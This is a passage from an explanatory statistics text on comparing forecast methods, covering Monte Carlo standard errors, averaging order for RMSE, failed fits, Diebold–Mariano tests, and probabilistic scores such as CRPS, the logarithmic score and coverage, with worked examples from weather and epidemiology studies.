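4. Calculate every measure for each predictor, and save the scores with the number of the realization.
5. Repeat, then summarize the differences between the two predictors' scores.

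The analyst has to refit the model every time because a different training sample generally gives a different model, as Fissler and colleagues point out. Testing a single fit on 500 series shows only how that fit performs, and one unlucky parameter estimate would affect all 500 scores.

Both predictors should forecast the same series. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend this even when the methods run in different software, because chance variation in the data then affects both alike. They also advise setting the random seed once for the whole study and saving the generator's state before each realization. In their example of a careless restart, three of the four values in the second data set were repeated from the first. The saved states also let the analyst recreate any series on which a fit failed.

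### The order of averaging

Žukovič and Hristopulos define their measures as double averages. Let $e_{ir}$ be the error on the $i$-th of $n$ held-out values in the $r$-th of $N$ realizations, and let $R_r$ be the correlation in that realization. Three of the definitions are then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|e_{ir}|, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}e_{ir}^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}R_r.$$

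The middle formula takes the square root before averaging over realizations. Žukovič and Hristopulos call this quantity the "mean root square error" but label it RMSE in their results, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether they took the root before or after averaging.

The position of the root can decide which predictor wins. Suppose predictors P and Q have these RMSEs in two realizations of equal length:

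| Predictor | Realization 1 | Realization 2 | Average RMSE | RMSE of all errors pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Q | 0.2 | 1.6 | **0.9** | 1.14 |

Q has the lower average RMSE. But if we average the squared errors over both realizations before taking the root, Q gets √((0.04 + 2.56)/2), or 1.14, and P wins. The two results are related by

$$(\text{pooled RMSE})^2 = (\text{average RMSE})^2 + \text{variance of the RMSEs}.$$

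For Q this is 1.30 = 0.81 + 0.49. Pooling therefore penalizes a predictor whose accuracy varies between realizations.

The choice between averaging the RMSEs and pooling the errors also affects which point forecast is best. With only one held-out value per realization, each RMSE is the size of one error, so the average RMSE is an MAE and the median minimizes it. The mean always gives the lowest pooled RMSE in expectation. Pooling suits someone whose losses grow with the square of the error, while the average RMSE better indicates the likely accuracy in one new series. Hristopulos and colleagues averaged the RMSEs in the 2025 experiment, and the pooled values cannot be calculated from those averages alone.

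ME, MAE and MARE are plain averages, so the order makes no difference if every realization has the same number of held-out values. Otherwise, pooling gives longer series more weight. For example, a series of 10 values with an ME of 1 and a series of 90 values with an ME of 0 have an average ME of 0.5 but a pooled ME of 0.1. Because MEs of opposite sign cancel, it also helps to report the average absolute ME. RRMSE behaves like RMSE because it also has a square root, except that a single observation near zero can dominate the pooled value.

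Averaging ratios of errors can give contradictory answers. If predictor P's errors are 1 and 2 in two realizations and predictor Q's are 2 and 1, the ratio of P's error to Q's averages (0.5 + 2)/2, or 1.25. The ratio of Q's error to P's also averages 1.25, so each predictor appears 25% worse than the other. The ratio of their average errors and the geometric mean of the ratios are both 1.

For correlations, analysts sometimes use Fisher's transformation,

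$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{1-R},$$

average the $z$ values, and convert the result back to a correlation. This stretches the scale near 1, so high correlations count for more. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.95 have a plain average of 0.575 but a Fisher average of 0.77. A predictor with correlations of 0.6 and 0.6 would win on the plain average and lose on the Fisher average.

Fisher's transformation suits several estimates of one underlying correlation, each computed from independent pairs that follow a bivariate normal distribution. The random variation of each transformed estimate then depends on the number of pairs and hardly at all on the correlation. But consecutive values of a smooth series are not independent, and the true quality of the forecasts may differ between realizations. The plain average, which Žukovič and Hristopulos use, is easier to interpret here and stays finite even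 if one correlation is exactly 1.

### How much chance is left in the average

Let $d_r$ be the mode's MAE minus the median's MAE in realization $r$. The realizations are independent, so the variance of the sum of $N$ differences is $N$ times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$. The average difference therefore has a standard error of

$$\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}},$$

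where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. This is the Monte Carlo standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if someone repeated the whole simulation with new random numbers.

In the 2025 experiment, the average difference in MAE over 500 series was 0.022. Suppose the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is then 0.0045, and a 95% confidence interval for the true mean difference runs from 0.013 to 0.031. The predictor that is worse on average would still have the lower MAE in about 41% of the series.

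| Number of series | Standard error of the average difference | Chance that the worse predictor leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.014 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.4% |
| 500 | 0.0045 | Less than one in a million |

The standard error is calculated from the difference between the two predictors' scores on each series, not from each set of scores separately. If each predictor's MAE has a standard deviation of 0.15 between series, a standard deviation of 0.10 for the difference implies that the two MAEs have a correlation of 0.78, because series that are hard for one predictor tend to be hard for the other. Testing the predictors on separate sets of 500 series would remove this correlation and raise the standard error to 0.0095. Each predictor would then need 2,250 series to match the standard error of the paired comparison.

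Because the scores are paired, a reader also cannot calculate the standard error of the difference from the separate standard errors of the two averages. A paper should report the standard error of the difference or publish the scores for every realization.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the usual normal approximation applies to averages such as MAE and mean squared error, but not to RMSE, by which they mean the square root of one pooled average. The standard error above still applies to an average of 500 separate RMSEs, because that is an ordinary average. For a pooled RMSE, the analyst can test the difference in mean squared error instead.

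Few simulation studies have reported this uncertainty. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulations from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors.

### Choosing the number of realizations

Turning the formula around gives the number of realizations needed for a chosen standard error:

$$N = \left(\frac{s_d}{\text{desired standard error}}\right)^2.$$

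In an example from Morris and colleagues, the estimates have a standard deviation of at most 0.2, and a standard error of 0.005 takes 1,600 repetitions. For our two predictors, an analyst who cares about differences in MAE as small as 0.01 might want a standard error of 0.002, which takes (0.10/0.002)², or 2,500 series. Halving the standard error requires four times as many series.

The standard deviation has to come from a pilot run. With 51 pilot series and normal differences, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 10%, so the required number of series is uncertain by about 20%. Many researchers skip this calculation. Of the 87 articles in the review that reported a number of repetitions, only four gave any reason for it. Common choices were 500 and 1,000.

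Adding realizations until the standard error is small enough does little harm. But adding them until one predictor is significantly ahead makes a false winner more likely, because each extra look at the results is another opportunity for a random difference to appear significant. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study of medical prediction models, set its numbers of repetitions from a pilot and did not change them after any main result was seen. It used 500 repetitions for the established methods and 100 to 200 for most of the others.

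A very large simulation can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. With 50,000 series, the standard error in our example would be 0.00045, so a difference of 0.001 would be significant under the usual test even though it is only 0.3% of the MAE. The size of the difference and its interval are more useful than whether it is significant.

### Medians, win shares and whole distributions

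Suppose method A has an error of 1 in nine series out of ten and 20 in the tenth, while method B always has an error of 1.5. A has the smaller error in 90% of the series and the lower median error (1 versus 1.5), but its average error is 2.9, almost twice B's. A forecaster who can recognize and discard an absurd forecast might still choose A, but B would be better for an automatic system that acts on every forecast.

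The average is the right summary if the total error over many series matters. The median describes a typical series, and the win share gives the chance that one predictor beats the other in a single series. Medians are particularly useful for RRMSE, which has a long upper tail in the 2025 experiment, but they should be reported with the average. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) warn in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* that medians and trimmed averages can hide a method's worst failures.

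Comparing two forecasts on the same set of series requires the median of their paired score differences. If A's errors on three series are 1, 2 and 3 and B's are 2, 3 and 1, both medians are 2. But A has the lower error on two of the three series, and the median of the differences (A minus B) is −1.

These summaries have Monte Carlo errors too. A win share $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is about 2.2 percentage points for a share of 41% over 500 series. For the median of 500 differences, the analyst can sort them and use about the 228th and 273rd values as the ends of a 95% interval, whatever the shape of the distribution.

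A graph can show problems that summary statistics miss. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure for analyzing clinical trials that gave the right estimate on average, but a histogram of its estimates had two peaks, one on each side of the true value, and almost no estimates near it. A good graph for comparing two predictors plots one's score against the other's, with one point for each series. Points far from the diagonal show which series to examine.

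### Counting failed fits

Some fits return no result or an absurd one. Dropping these fits from the average can favor the method that fails more often. Suppose there are 80 easy series and 20 hard ones. Method A has an error of 1 on each easy series and 5 on each hard one, so its average error is 1.8. Method B has an error of 1.2 on each easy series and fails on all the hard ones. If the analyst averages only the successful fits, Method B has an average error of 1.2 and appears better, even though it was worse on every series that both methods could fit.

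Pawel and colleagues examined 482 simulation studies published in four journals. Only 23% mentioned failures at all, even to report that there were none, and 14% clearly reported how they handled them or that none had occurred. When a study did describe its handling, the most common choice was to drop only the failed method's result, as in the example above. The main alternatives are:

- **Dropping the whole realization for every method.** All methods then face the same data, but the remaining series may be unusually easy or otherwise unrepresentative.
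- **Substituting a simpler method's result.** This imitates a practitioner who falls back on a standard method, but the score then describes a mixture of two methods.
- **Running extra realizations to replace the lost ones.** This restores the sample size but not the missing kinds of series.

Excluding realizations in which a method failed can reverse the conclusion about another method. Pawel and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of seven ways to combine published studies, in a setting where the true effect was zero and a good test should give a false positive 5% of the time. One standard method did so in about 2% of all realizations, which made it look too cautious. Another method failed in 77% of them because it needs statistically significant studies. When they dropped every realization in which any method had failed, the remaining ones had more significant results by chance, and the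 standard method's false positive rate rose to about 7%, which made it look too lenient.

In the 2025 experiment, both predictors use the same fit, so leaving out the 31 suspicious series removed the same data for both and kept the comparison fair.

Sometimes a measure cannot be calculated even when the fit succeeds. Žukovič and Hristopulos, for example, could not calculate MARE for one data set because it contained zeros. In another case, their kriging program failed to fit measurements of background radiation, so they used published kriging results and marked the substitution in their table.

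The safest course is to define a failed fit and decide how to handle it before seeing any scores, then report the number of failures for each method. Otherwise an analyst can, even unintentionally, pick the rule that favors a preferred method. In the 2026 study of medical prediction models, the rule was never to redraw a data set, even if no patient in it had the outcome to be predicted.

### Testing the difference on one real record

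With only one record, the differences have to come from separate times within it. The usual method is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe its test statistic as essentially a robust t-statistic, meaning the average difference divided by a standard error that allows for correlation among the differences.

First, choose a loss $L$, such as the squared or absolute error, and calculate the difference in loss at each of the $T$ test times:

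$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t}).$$

A positive $d_t$ means that the first forecast did worse at time $t$. Next, calculate the average difference $\bar d$. Then estimate its standard error, allowing for the fact that differences at neighboring times tend to be alike. If $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart, the long-run variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma_k,$$

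and the test statistic is

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/T}}.$$

In a long record, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The formula includes the covariances because the variance of a sum depends on the covariance of every pair of terms, and nearby terms are not independent. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) explains that a persistent lead is therefore noisier evidence than an equal average lead from unrelated days.

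Suppose the average difference is 0.3 over 60 days, with a standard deviation of 1. If the days were independent, the statistic would be 2.32, which is significant. If the correlation is instead 0.5 between consecutive days, 0.25 between days two apart, and so on, the long-run variance is three times as large and the statistic falls to 1.34, which is not significant.

The test can compare forecasts by any measure that averages a separate loss for each time, such as MAE, MARE, mean squared error or mean squared relative error. It does not apply to R. It would be pointless for ME, because the difference between two signed errors is the difference between the two forecasts, whatever the outcome.

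### Why short records mislead

The long-run variance is hard to estimate from few observations. Diebold and Mariano proposed including covariances only up to $h-1$ steps apart for forecasts $h$ steps ahead, because the errors of an ideal forecast are uncorrelated beyond that. The errors of real forecasts often stay correlated for longer. The estimate can also be negative, which leaves no valid statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this happens frequently for forecasts several steps ahead.

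Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare several repairs. One, from 1997, multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and uses a slightly higher threshold. For 75 observations and forecasts 12 steps ahead, this lowers the statistic by 15%. "Fixed-smoothing" tests include correlations over a longer span and raise the threshold to allow for the poor estimate of the variance. A simpler option divides the record into a few blocks, averages the differences within each block, and applies an ordinary t-test to the block averages.

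Shin and Schor applied these tests to professional forecasts of US economic growth in the current quarter. They compared the squared errors with those of a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016.

| Test | Statistic | Threshold at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.79 | 1.96 |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 |
| Fixed-smoothing, longer span of correlations | 2.26 | 2.64 |
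| Five blocks of eight quarters | 2.15 | 2.78 |

The first two tests favor the professionals, but the last two are inconclusive. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result when the tests disagree, and their simulations support this. With 75 observations, forecasts 12 steps ahead and no true difference, the original test found a significant difference 16% of the time instead of 5%. The 1997 correction reduced this to 11%, and the fixed-smoothing test in the table reduced it to 5%.

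No correction to the test can make up for the information a short record lacks. When Shin and Schor simulated one-step-ahead forecasts that did differ in accuracy, the same fixed-smoothing test, adjusted to have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, detected the difference only 13% of the time with 75 observations, compared with 81% with 1,000. A nonsignificant result on a short record is therefore weak evidence that two predictors are equally good.

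Even a long record may not show whether a small difference in error is real. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two groups of neural networks with the simple forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the test statistics were 1.35 and 1.15 in favor of the simple forecast. The paper rightly does not call the methods equal and concludes that the test lacked power. For the first comparison, a 95% interval for the difference runs from a small advantage for the networks to an advantage for the simple forecast about two and a half times the one observed.

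The test also assumes that the loss differences keep the same average and variability over time and that their correlation fades as the time between them grows, as *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) sets out. The 51 loss differences for one series in the 2025 experiment do not meet these conditions. The forecasts all start from the same origin, so the median and mode forecasts tend to move apart as the horizon grows, which changes the expected difference in loss. The 51 steps also cover only about one swing of the process. Valid testing would need a much longer record, a rolling origin and a separate test for each horizon.

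Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, adds that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models, and recommends simpler full-sample methods for choosing between models. The median and the mode of one fitted distribution are two sets of forecasts from the same model, so this objection does not rule out using the test to compare them.

### Why new splits are not new realizations

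Averaging over random splits of one dataset, as a substitute for missing realizations, has a different meaning from averaging over new realizations. Žukovič and Hristopulos use the same double averages for both. For their simulated maps, the second average covers 100 new realizations. For the Swiss soil data, it covers 100 splits of the same measurements, with 85 for training and 174 for testing.

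Any two of those test sets share about 117 points on average, or two-thirds of their data. Their scores are therefore far from independent, and dividing the standard deviation by √100 gives a standard error that is too small. Going from 100 splits to 10,000 would make it ten times smaller without adding any soil samples.

Resampling a record with replacement has a similar limit. Morris and colleagues point out that it typically uses only one data-generating mechanism, an imaginary population with exactly the characteristics of the observed data. If the record happened to contain few low values, the resampled versions will too. Elogne and Hristopulos, in *On the Inference of Spatial Continuity using Spartan Random Field Models*, note that such chance features of a single sample often dominate estimates of a random process's variance.

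### When the simulated process is unlike the world

A Monte Carlo standard error does not include the uncertainty from choosing the process to simulate. If that process is wrong, averaging over a million series gives a very precise estimate of the forecast error for the simulated process, but not for the real one.

In tests by Žukovič and Hristopulos, the better method depended on how rough the simulated maps were. Kriging had lower errors than their own method on fairly smooth maps, but the gap closed as the maps got rougher, and their method had lower errors on the roughest ones. A researcher who simulated only one level of roughness could have found either method better, depending on the level, and reported a small standard error for the difference.

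Morris and colleagues advise varying the features of the simulated process to see whether it favors one of the methods. *Tidy simulation* (2025) also counts the varied conditions among the most important things for a study to present. Varying the features in every combination is best, because their effects may interact. If that takes too long, Morris and colleagues suggest changing one feature at a time, using the results to predict what will happen when two change together, and then running that combination to check the prediction.

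Real data can guide the choice of simulation settings. In the review by Morris and colleagues, 69 of the 97 studies that simulated from a formula did not base the formula's parameters on any data. The most careful study drew its settings from 14,886 published meta-analyses.

An analyst with one real record can also check whether it is typical of the simulated series. For the median and the mode, the share of time spent near each peak matters most. If the real series spends 40% of its time at low values and only 2 of 500 simulated series do the same, the simulation probably has the wrong balance between the peaks, and its ranking may not hold for the real series. The analyst can also simulate from one process and fit a model that assumes another, since fitted models are usually somewhat wrong in practice.

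## Checking the spread of the forecast

All six measures use only the point forecast and the outcome. Two predictive distributions with the same point forecast therefore get identical scores, even if one is far too narrow and the other far too wide.

Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three forecasters issue normal distributions centered on 0, with standard deviations of 0.25, 1 and 3. Only the second forecaster is right, but all three distributions have a mean, median and mode of 0, so they give the same point forecast.

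| Forecast's standard deviation | ME | MAE | RMSE | 95% interval | Outcomes inside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.798 | 1 | −0.49 to 0.49 | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.798 | 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.798 | 1 | −5.88 to 5.88 | Nearly 100% |

The other three measures do not help either, because any constant forecast of zero has a MARE and RRMSE of 1 and an undefined R. Yet someone who trusts the first forecaster expects one outcome in twenty to fall outside the interval, but more than three in five do.

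### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predictive distribution with the outcome. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\right)^2dz.$$

The second term is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upward, which is the distribution a forecaster would issue if they already knew the outcome. CRPS adds up the squared difference between the two distributions. It has the same units as the data, and lower is better.

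If the forecast is a single value $x$, then $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $x$. The gap is 1 between $x$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is $|x-y|$, the absolute error. The average CRPS of a set of point forecasts is therefore their MAE, so an analyst can compare point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale.

Weather services usually express a predictive distribution as an ensemble, a set of model runs (called members) with slightly different starting conditions. For an ensemble, an equivalent formula is easier to use:

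$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose an ensemble has two members, 2 and 4, and the outcome is 5. The average distance to the outcome is 2. Two random draws differ by 2 half the time and by 0 otherwise, an average of 1, so the CRPS is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5.

The same formula gives the expected CRPS of the three forecasters. If the forecast has standard deviation $s$, its draws differ from the outcomes by a normal variable with variance $1+s^2$, and from one another by a normal variable with variance $2s^2$. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

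$$E[\mathrm{CRPS}]=\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The expected CRPS is 0.681 for the narrow forecast, 0.564 for the correct one and 0.831 for the wide one. The wide forecast does worse than a point forecast of 0, whose expected CRPS is its MAE of 0.798.

CRPS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. This extends consistency from one feature of the distribution to the whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call CRPS the most popular score in meteorology for numerical quantities.

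An average CRPS can mislead when some outcomes are much harder to predict than others. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, consider two normal quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. A forecast spread three times the correct size raises the expected CRPS of the first by 0.027, while a spread only 50% too large raises that of the second by 0.028. The average is therefore a poor guide to the forecasts of the less variable quantity. Some users may still want this weighting. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts, where weighting every county equally would give more importance to people in small counties.

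The formula above treats the members as the entire forecast, so a small ensemble scores worse on average than the distribution its members came from. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a "fair" version that corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different members. In the two-member example, it lowers the CRPS from 1.5 to 1. The correction assumes that the members are independent draws, but some neural networks break this assumption by adjusting all the members together. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) describes such a network, which appeared to improve nine-member temperature forecasts for weeks two to six, and warns against trusting that result.

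### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score uses only the height of the predictive density $f$ at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f,y)=-\ln f(y).$$

Lower scores are again better. The average score over the data is the negative log-likelihood from the comparison of normal and Laplace errors, divided by $n$. The score is also proper, so the correct forecast has the lowest expected score.

| Forecast's standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
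| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.681 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 2.07 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one on CRPS but much worse on the logarithmic score. More data would not resolve this difference. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to depend on how the forecast will be used. The logarithmic score matters to an insurer that could be ruined by an event forecast as almost impossible.

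The same sensitivity is the logarithmic score's main weakness. An outcome of 2 gives the narrow forecaster a score of 31.5, compared with 2.9 for the correct one, so a single mistyped observation can determine which forecaster scores better. Held and Meyer (2018) warn in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* that for simulated counts the score is infinite if the observed count never occurs in the simulation. The score also gives no credit for probability placed on values near the outcome. Switching from inches to millimeters adds 3.23 to every score, so only differences between scores in the same units are meaningful.

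Held and Meyer compared forecasts of flu-like illness in Switzerland for 30 weeks ahead over four seasons. A count model called glarma had the lowest RMSE of five methods, 5,558 cases, against 6,527 for a simple forecast from past years. But the simple forecast had the better logarithmic score, 8.86 against 9.12. On a third score, which uses only the mean and variance of each forecast, glarma was the worst of the five, which Held and Meyer attribute to its overly wide distributions. Four seasons are too few to say which method is better in general, but they do show that the method with the lowest RMSE can produce a poor forecast distribution.

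### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval. A central 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the predictive distribution, so about 95% of outcomes should fall inside it. Coverage is easier to interpret than either score. A CRPS of 0.681 means little on its own, but 38% coverage for a 95% interval is clearly too low and means the intervals are too narrow for the forecast's errors.

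A forecast can have good coverage and still not be useful. For the river in the earlier example, a forecaster who ignores all recent data and always issues the long-run distribution has exactly 95% coverage, with an interval 39 inches wide. The best forecast for tomorrow has the same coverage with an interval of 17 inches. A forecaster could even reach 95% by issuing an unlimited interval on 19 days out of 20 and an absurd one on the twentieth. Held and Meyer repeat the usual principle of making the distribution as narrow as possible while keeping it calibrated, meaning statistically consistent with the outcomes.

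The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The expected score is 17.1 for the narrow forecaster, 4.7 for the correct one and 11.8 for the wide one. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) supports using the score for central intervals. It also proves that the shortest interval with a given coverage has no strictly consistent measure for the kinds of distributions that matter in practice, a problem it shares with the mode.

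Coverage at one level can also miss errors elsewhere in the distribution. A fuller check is to record, for each outcome, the forecast probability of a value at or below it. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the narrow forecaster, 75% of them would fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, instead of 20%.

All these checks are less reliable on short test segments. Even if a forecast is correct and the outcomes are independent, five or more of 51 outcomes will fall outside the 95% interval about 11% of the time, which gives a coverage of about 90% or less. Coverage varies even more when the outcomes are correlated. The 500 series of the 2025 experiment would have allowed a much more reliable check. The low estimates of the latent standard deviation there would tend to make the intervals too narrow, which none of the six published measures could show directly.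 Coverage and CRPS would not have helped to choose between the median and the mode, because both predictors come from the same distribution and would have had identical scores.

### Temperature models that RMSE could not separate

Jewson (2003), in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, met this problem with real forecasts. The data were a year of 51-member ensemble forecasts of daily temperature at London's Heathrow airport, from one to ten days ahead. Jewson turned each ensemble into a normal distribution in four ways. All four corrected the ensemble's mean with a straight line, but they set the standard deviation differently:

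- **Regression** used a constant, estimated from past errors.
- **Spread-only** used the ensemble's own standard deviation.
- **Spread-scaling** multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by a constant.
- **Spread-regression** used a constant plus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation.

Regression, spread-scaling and spread-regression had almost the same RMSE, and spread-only was slightly worse, but the methods differed on a score calculated from the likelihood. By that score, spread-only was worse at one and two days ahead than forecasting the usual distribution of temperatures for the season, although its RMSE at those lead times was nearly as good as regression's. The ensemble was far too narrow at short range. Spread-scaling also scored much worse than regression one day ahead.

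Spread-regression did slightly better than the other models on the data used to fit it, but the advantage disappeared when Jewson fitted the models on one half of the year and tested them on the other. Jewson therefore advised users to ignore the ensemble's spread until better evidence appeared. One station and one year are weak evidence for that advice, and weather ensembles have changed a great deal since, but the comparison shows why RMSE alone could not have settled whether to use the spread.

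### Two scores for current forecasts

Neural networks now often replace Jewson's regressions. In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Mihalina (2026) trained several networks to turn a 51-member ensemble into a normal distribution for temperature. They trained each network once to minimize CRPS and again with an added penalty for wide intervals. The table gives results for 2018 at 122 European stations. The interval should contain 96.2% of outcomes.

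| Forecast | RMSE | CRPS | Interval width | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ensemble | 2.081 | 1.198 | 4.36 | 69.6% |
| Basic network | 1.848 | 1.020 | 6.98 | 93.6% |
| Basic network, width penalty | 1.847 | 0.993 | 6.11 | 91.4% |
| Network retrained daily | 1.957 | 1.009 | 7.87 | 96.2% |
| Network retrained daily, width penalty | 1.903 | 1.004 | 7.08 | 94.5% |

Adding the penalty to the basic network lowered CRPS by 2.6% but barely changed RMSE. Of the two networks trained without a penalty, the basic one has the lower RMSE but the higher CRPS. The other, which is retrained daily, has almost perfect coverage, although its RMSE is the highest of all the networks in the study.

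In the basic network, the penalty improved CRPS but moved coverage further from its target, so neither measure is enough on its own. Part of the CRPS gain may come from the training procedure, since the penalty also lowered the network's CRPS on the training data. This could not have happened if training without the penalty had fully minimized it.

Correcting an ensemble often improves its spread more than its center. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) reports that a simple statistical correction to wind gust forecasts at 169 stations lowered CRPS by 13%, from 1.120 to 0.972. Coverage rose from 68% to 92%, against a target of 90.5%. The mean squared error fell from 3.786 to 3.447, a reduction of only 5% in RMSE, so checking RMSE alone would have missed most of the improvement.

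### Why averaging an ensemble lowers RMSE

Averaging the members of an ensemble creates a new forecast, whereas averaging scores over many series doesn't change the forecasts. The ensemble average usually has a lower RMSE than any single member, but it may not resemble any of them.

Suppose the ensemble is correct, so that the outcome and the $M$ members are independent draws from the same distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between the outcome and one member has variance $\sigma^2+\sigma^2$, or $2\sigma^2$. The average of the members has variance $\sigma^2/M$, so its expected squared error is only $(1+1/M)\sigma^2$. A single member's RMSE is therefore larger than the average's by a factor of

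$$\sqrt{\frac{2M}{M+1}},$$

which is 1.34 for nine members. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) measured ratios of 1.33 to 1.35 in its main model's five-day forecasts.

The drawback of averaging is clearest when the members agree that something extreme will happen but disagree about where. Suppose a storm will drop 90 millimeters of rain on one of nine towns, each equally likely, and leave the others dry. Each of an ensemble's nine members predicts the storm over a different town. Their average is 10 millimeters in every town, which cannot happen and would not prompt a flood warning.

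| Forecast | RMSE (mm) | CRPS (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One member | 40.0 | 17.8 |
| Average of the nine members | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| No rain anywhere | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| All nine members, kept as a distribution | – | 8.9 |

The average has the lowest RMSE because it never misses by the full 90 millimeters. For the three single maps, CRPS equals the MAE, and a forecast of no rain anywhere scores better than the average on that measure. Keeping all nine members gives the lowest CRPS and preserves the one-in-nine chance of a flood in each town.

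Real ensembles behave the same way. In a nine-member seasonal rainfall forecast shown in *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting*, averaging removed the heavy rain that members predicted over the Pacific and put too much rain in dry areas such as California. The paper concludes that the average is unsuitable for predicting extremes.

A model that issues only one forecast can have the same fault. Alet and colleagues say most machine-learning weather models of this kind predict something close to the average. In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, Choi and Hong (2026) compared several of them with single ensemble members for a deep storm over the Southern Ocean. The members of their own model, Astra, still showed a sharp spiral of gales five days ahead, while the single-forecast models gave smoother maps, especially at ten days.

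Choi and Hong therefore report both CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble average. Astra's CRPS was 7.1% lower than that of the main European ensemble, and its RMSE was 6.1% lower. They also check whether the spread of the ensemble is about equal to the RMSE of its average, as it should be. Astra's ratio of spread to RMSE rose from 0.90 one day ahead to 1.00 at fifteen days, so its spread was slightly too small at first. A low RMSE does not rule out this problem. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) describes a regional ensemble that had too little spread but generally had a lower RMSE than the forecast it was compared with.

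Ensemble size also affects these comparisons. If an ensemble of nine members and one of fifty are drawn from the same correct distribution, the RMSEs of their averages differ by about 4%, though neither forecast is better founded.

### A minimum report

A report on a probabilistic forecast needs at least four results, all from the same held-out data:

1. **A point measure that matches the forecast.** Use RMSE if the point forecast is the mean and MAE if it is the median, and state which one it is.
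2. **The ME, with its sign convention.** For a mean forecast it should be near zero. A correct median forecast can have a nonzero ME if the distribution is skewed, so also give the share of outcomes above the forecast, which should be about half.
3. **One score for the whole distribution.** CRPS suits ensembles and simulations. The logarithmic score suits forecasts with an explicit density, particularly when underestimating rare outcomes would be costly.
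4. **Coverage, with its target and the average width of the interval.** Without the width, a reader cannot tell an informative forecast from a vague one.

For the basic temperature network without the penalty, Baran and Mihalina's tables give an RMSE of 1.848 for the mean, a CRPS of 1.020, coverage of 93.6% against a target of 96.2%, and an average interval width of 6.98. They omit only the ME, so a reader cannot tell whether the forecasts are too warm or too cold on average.
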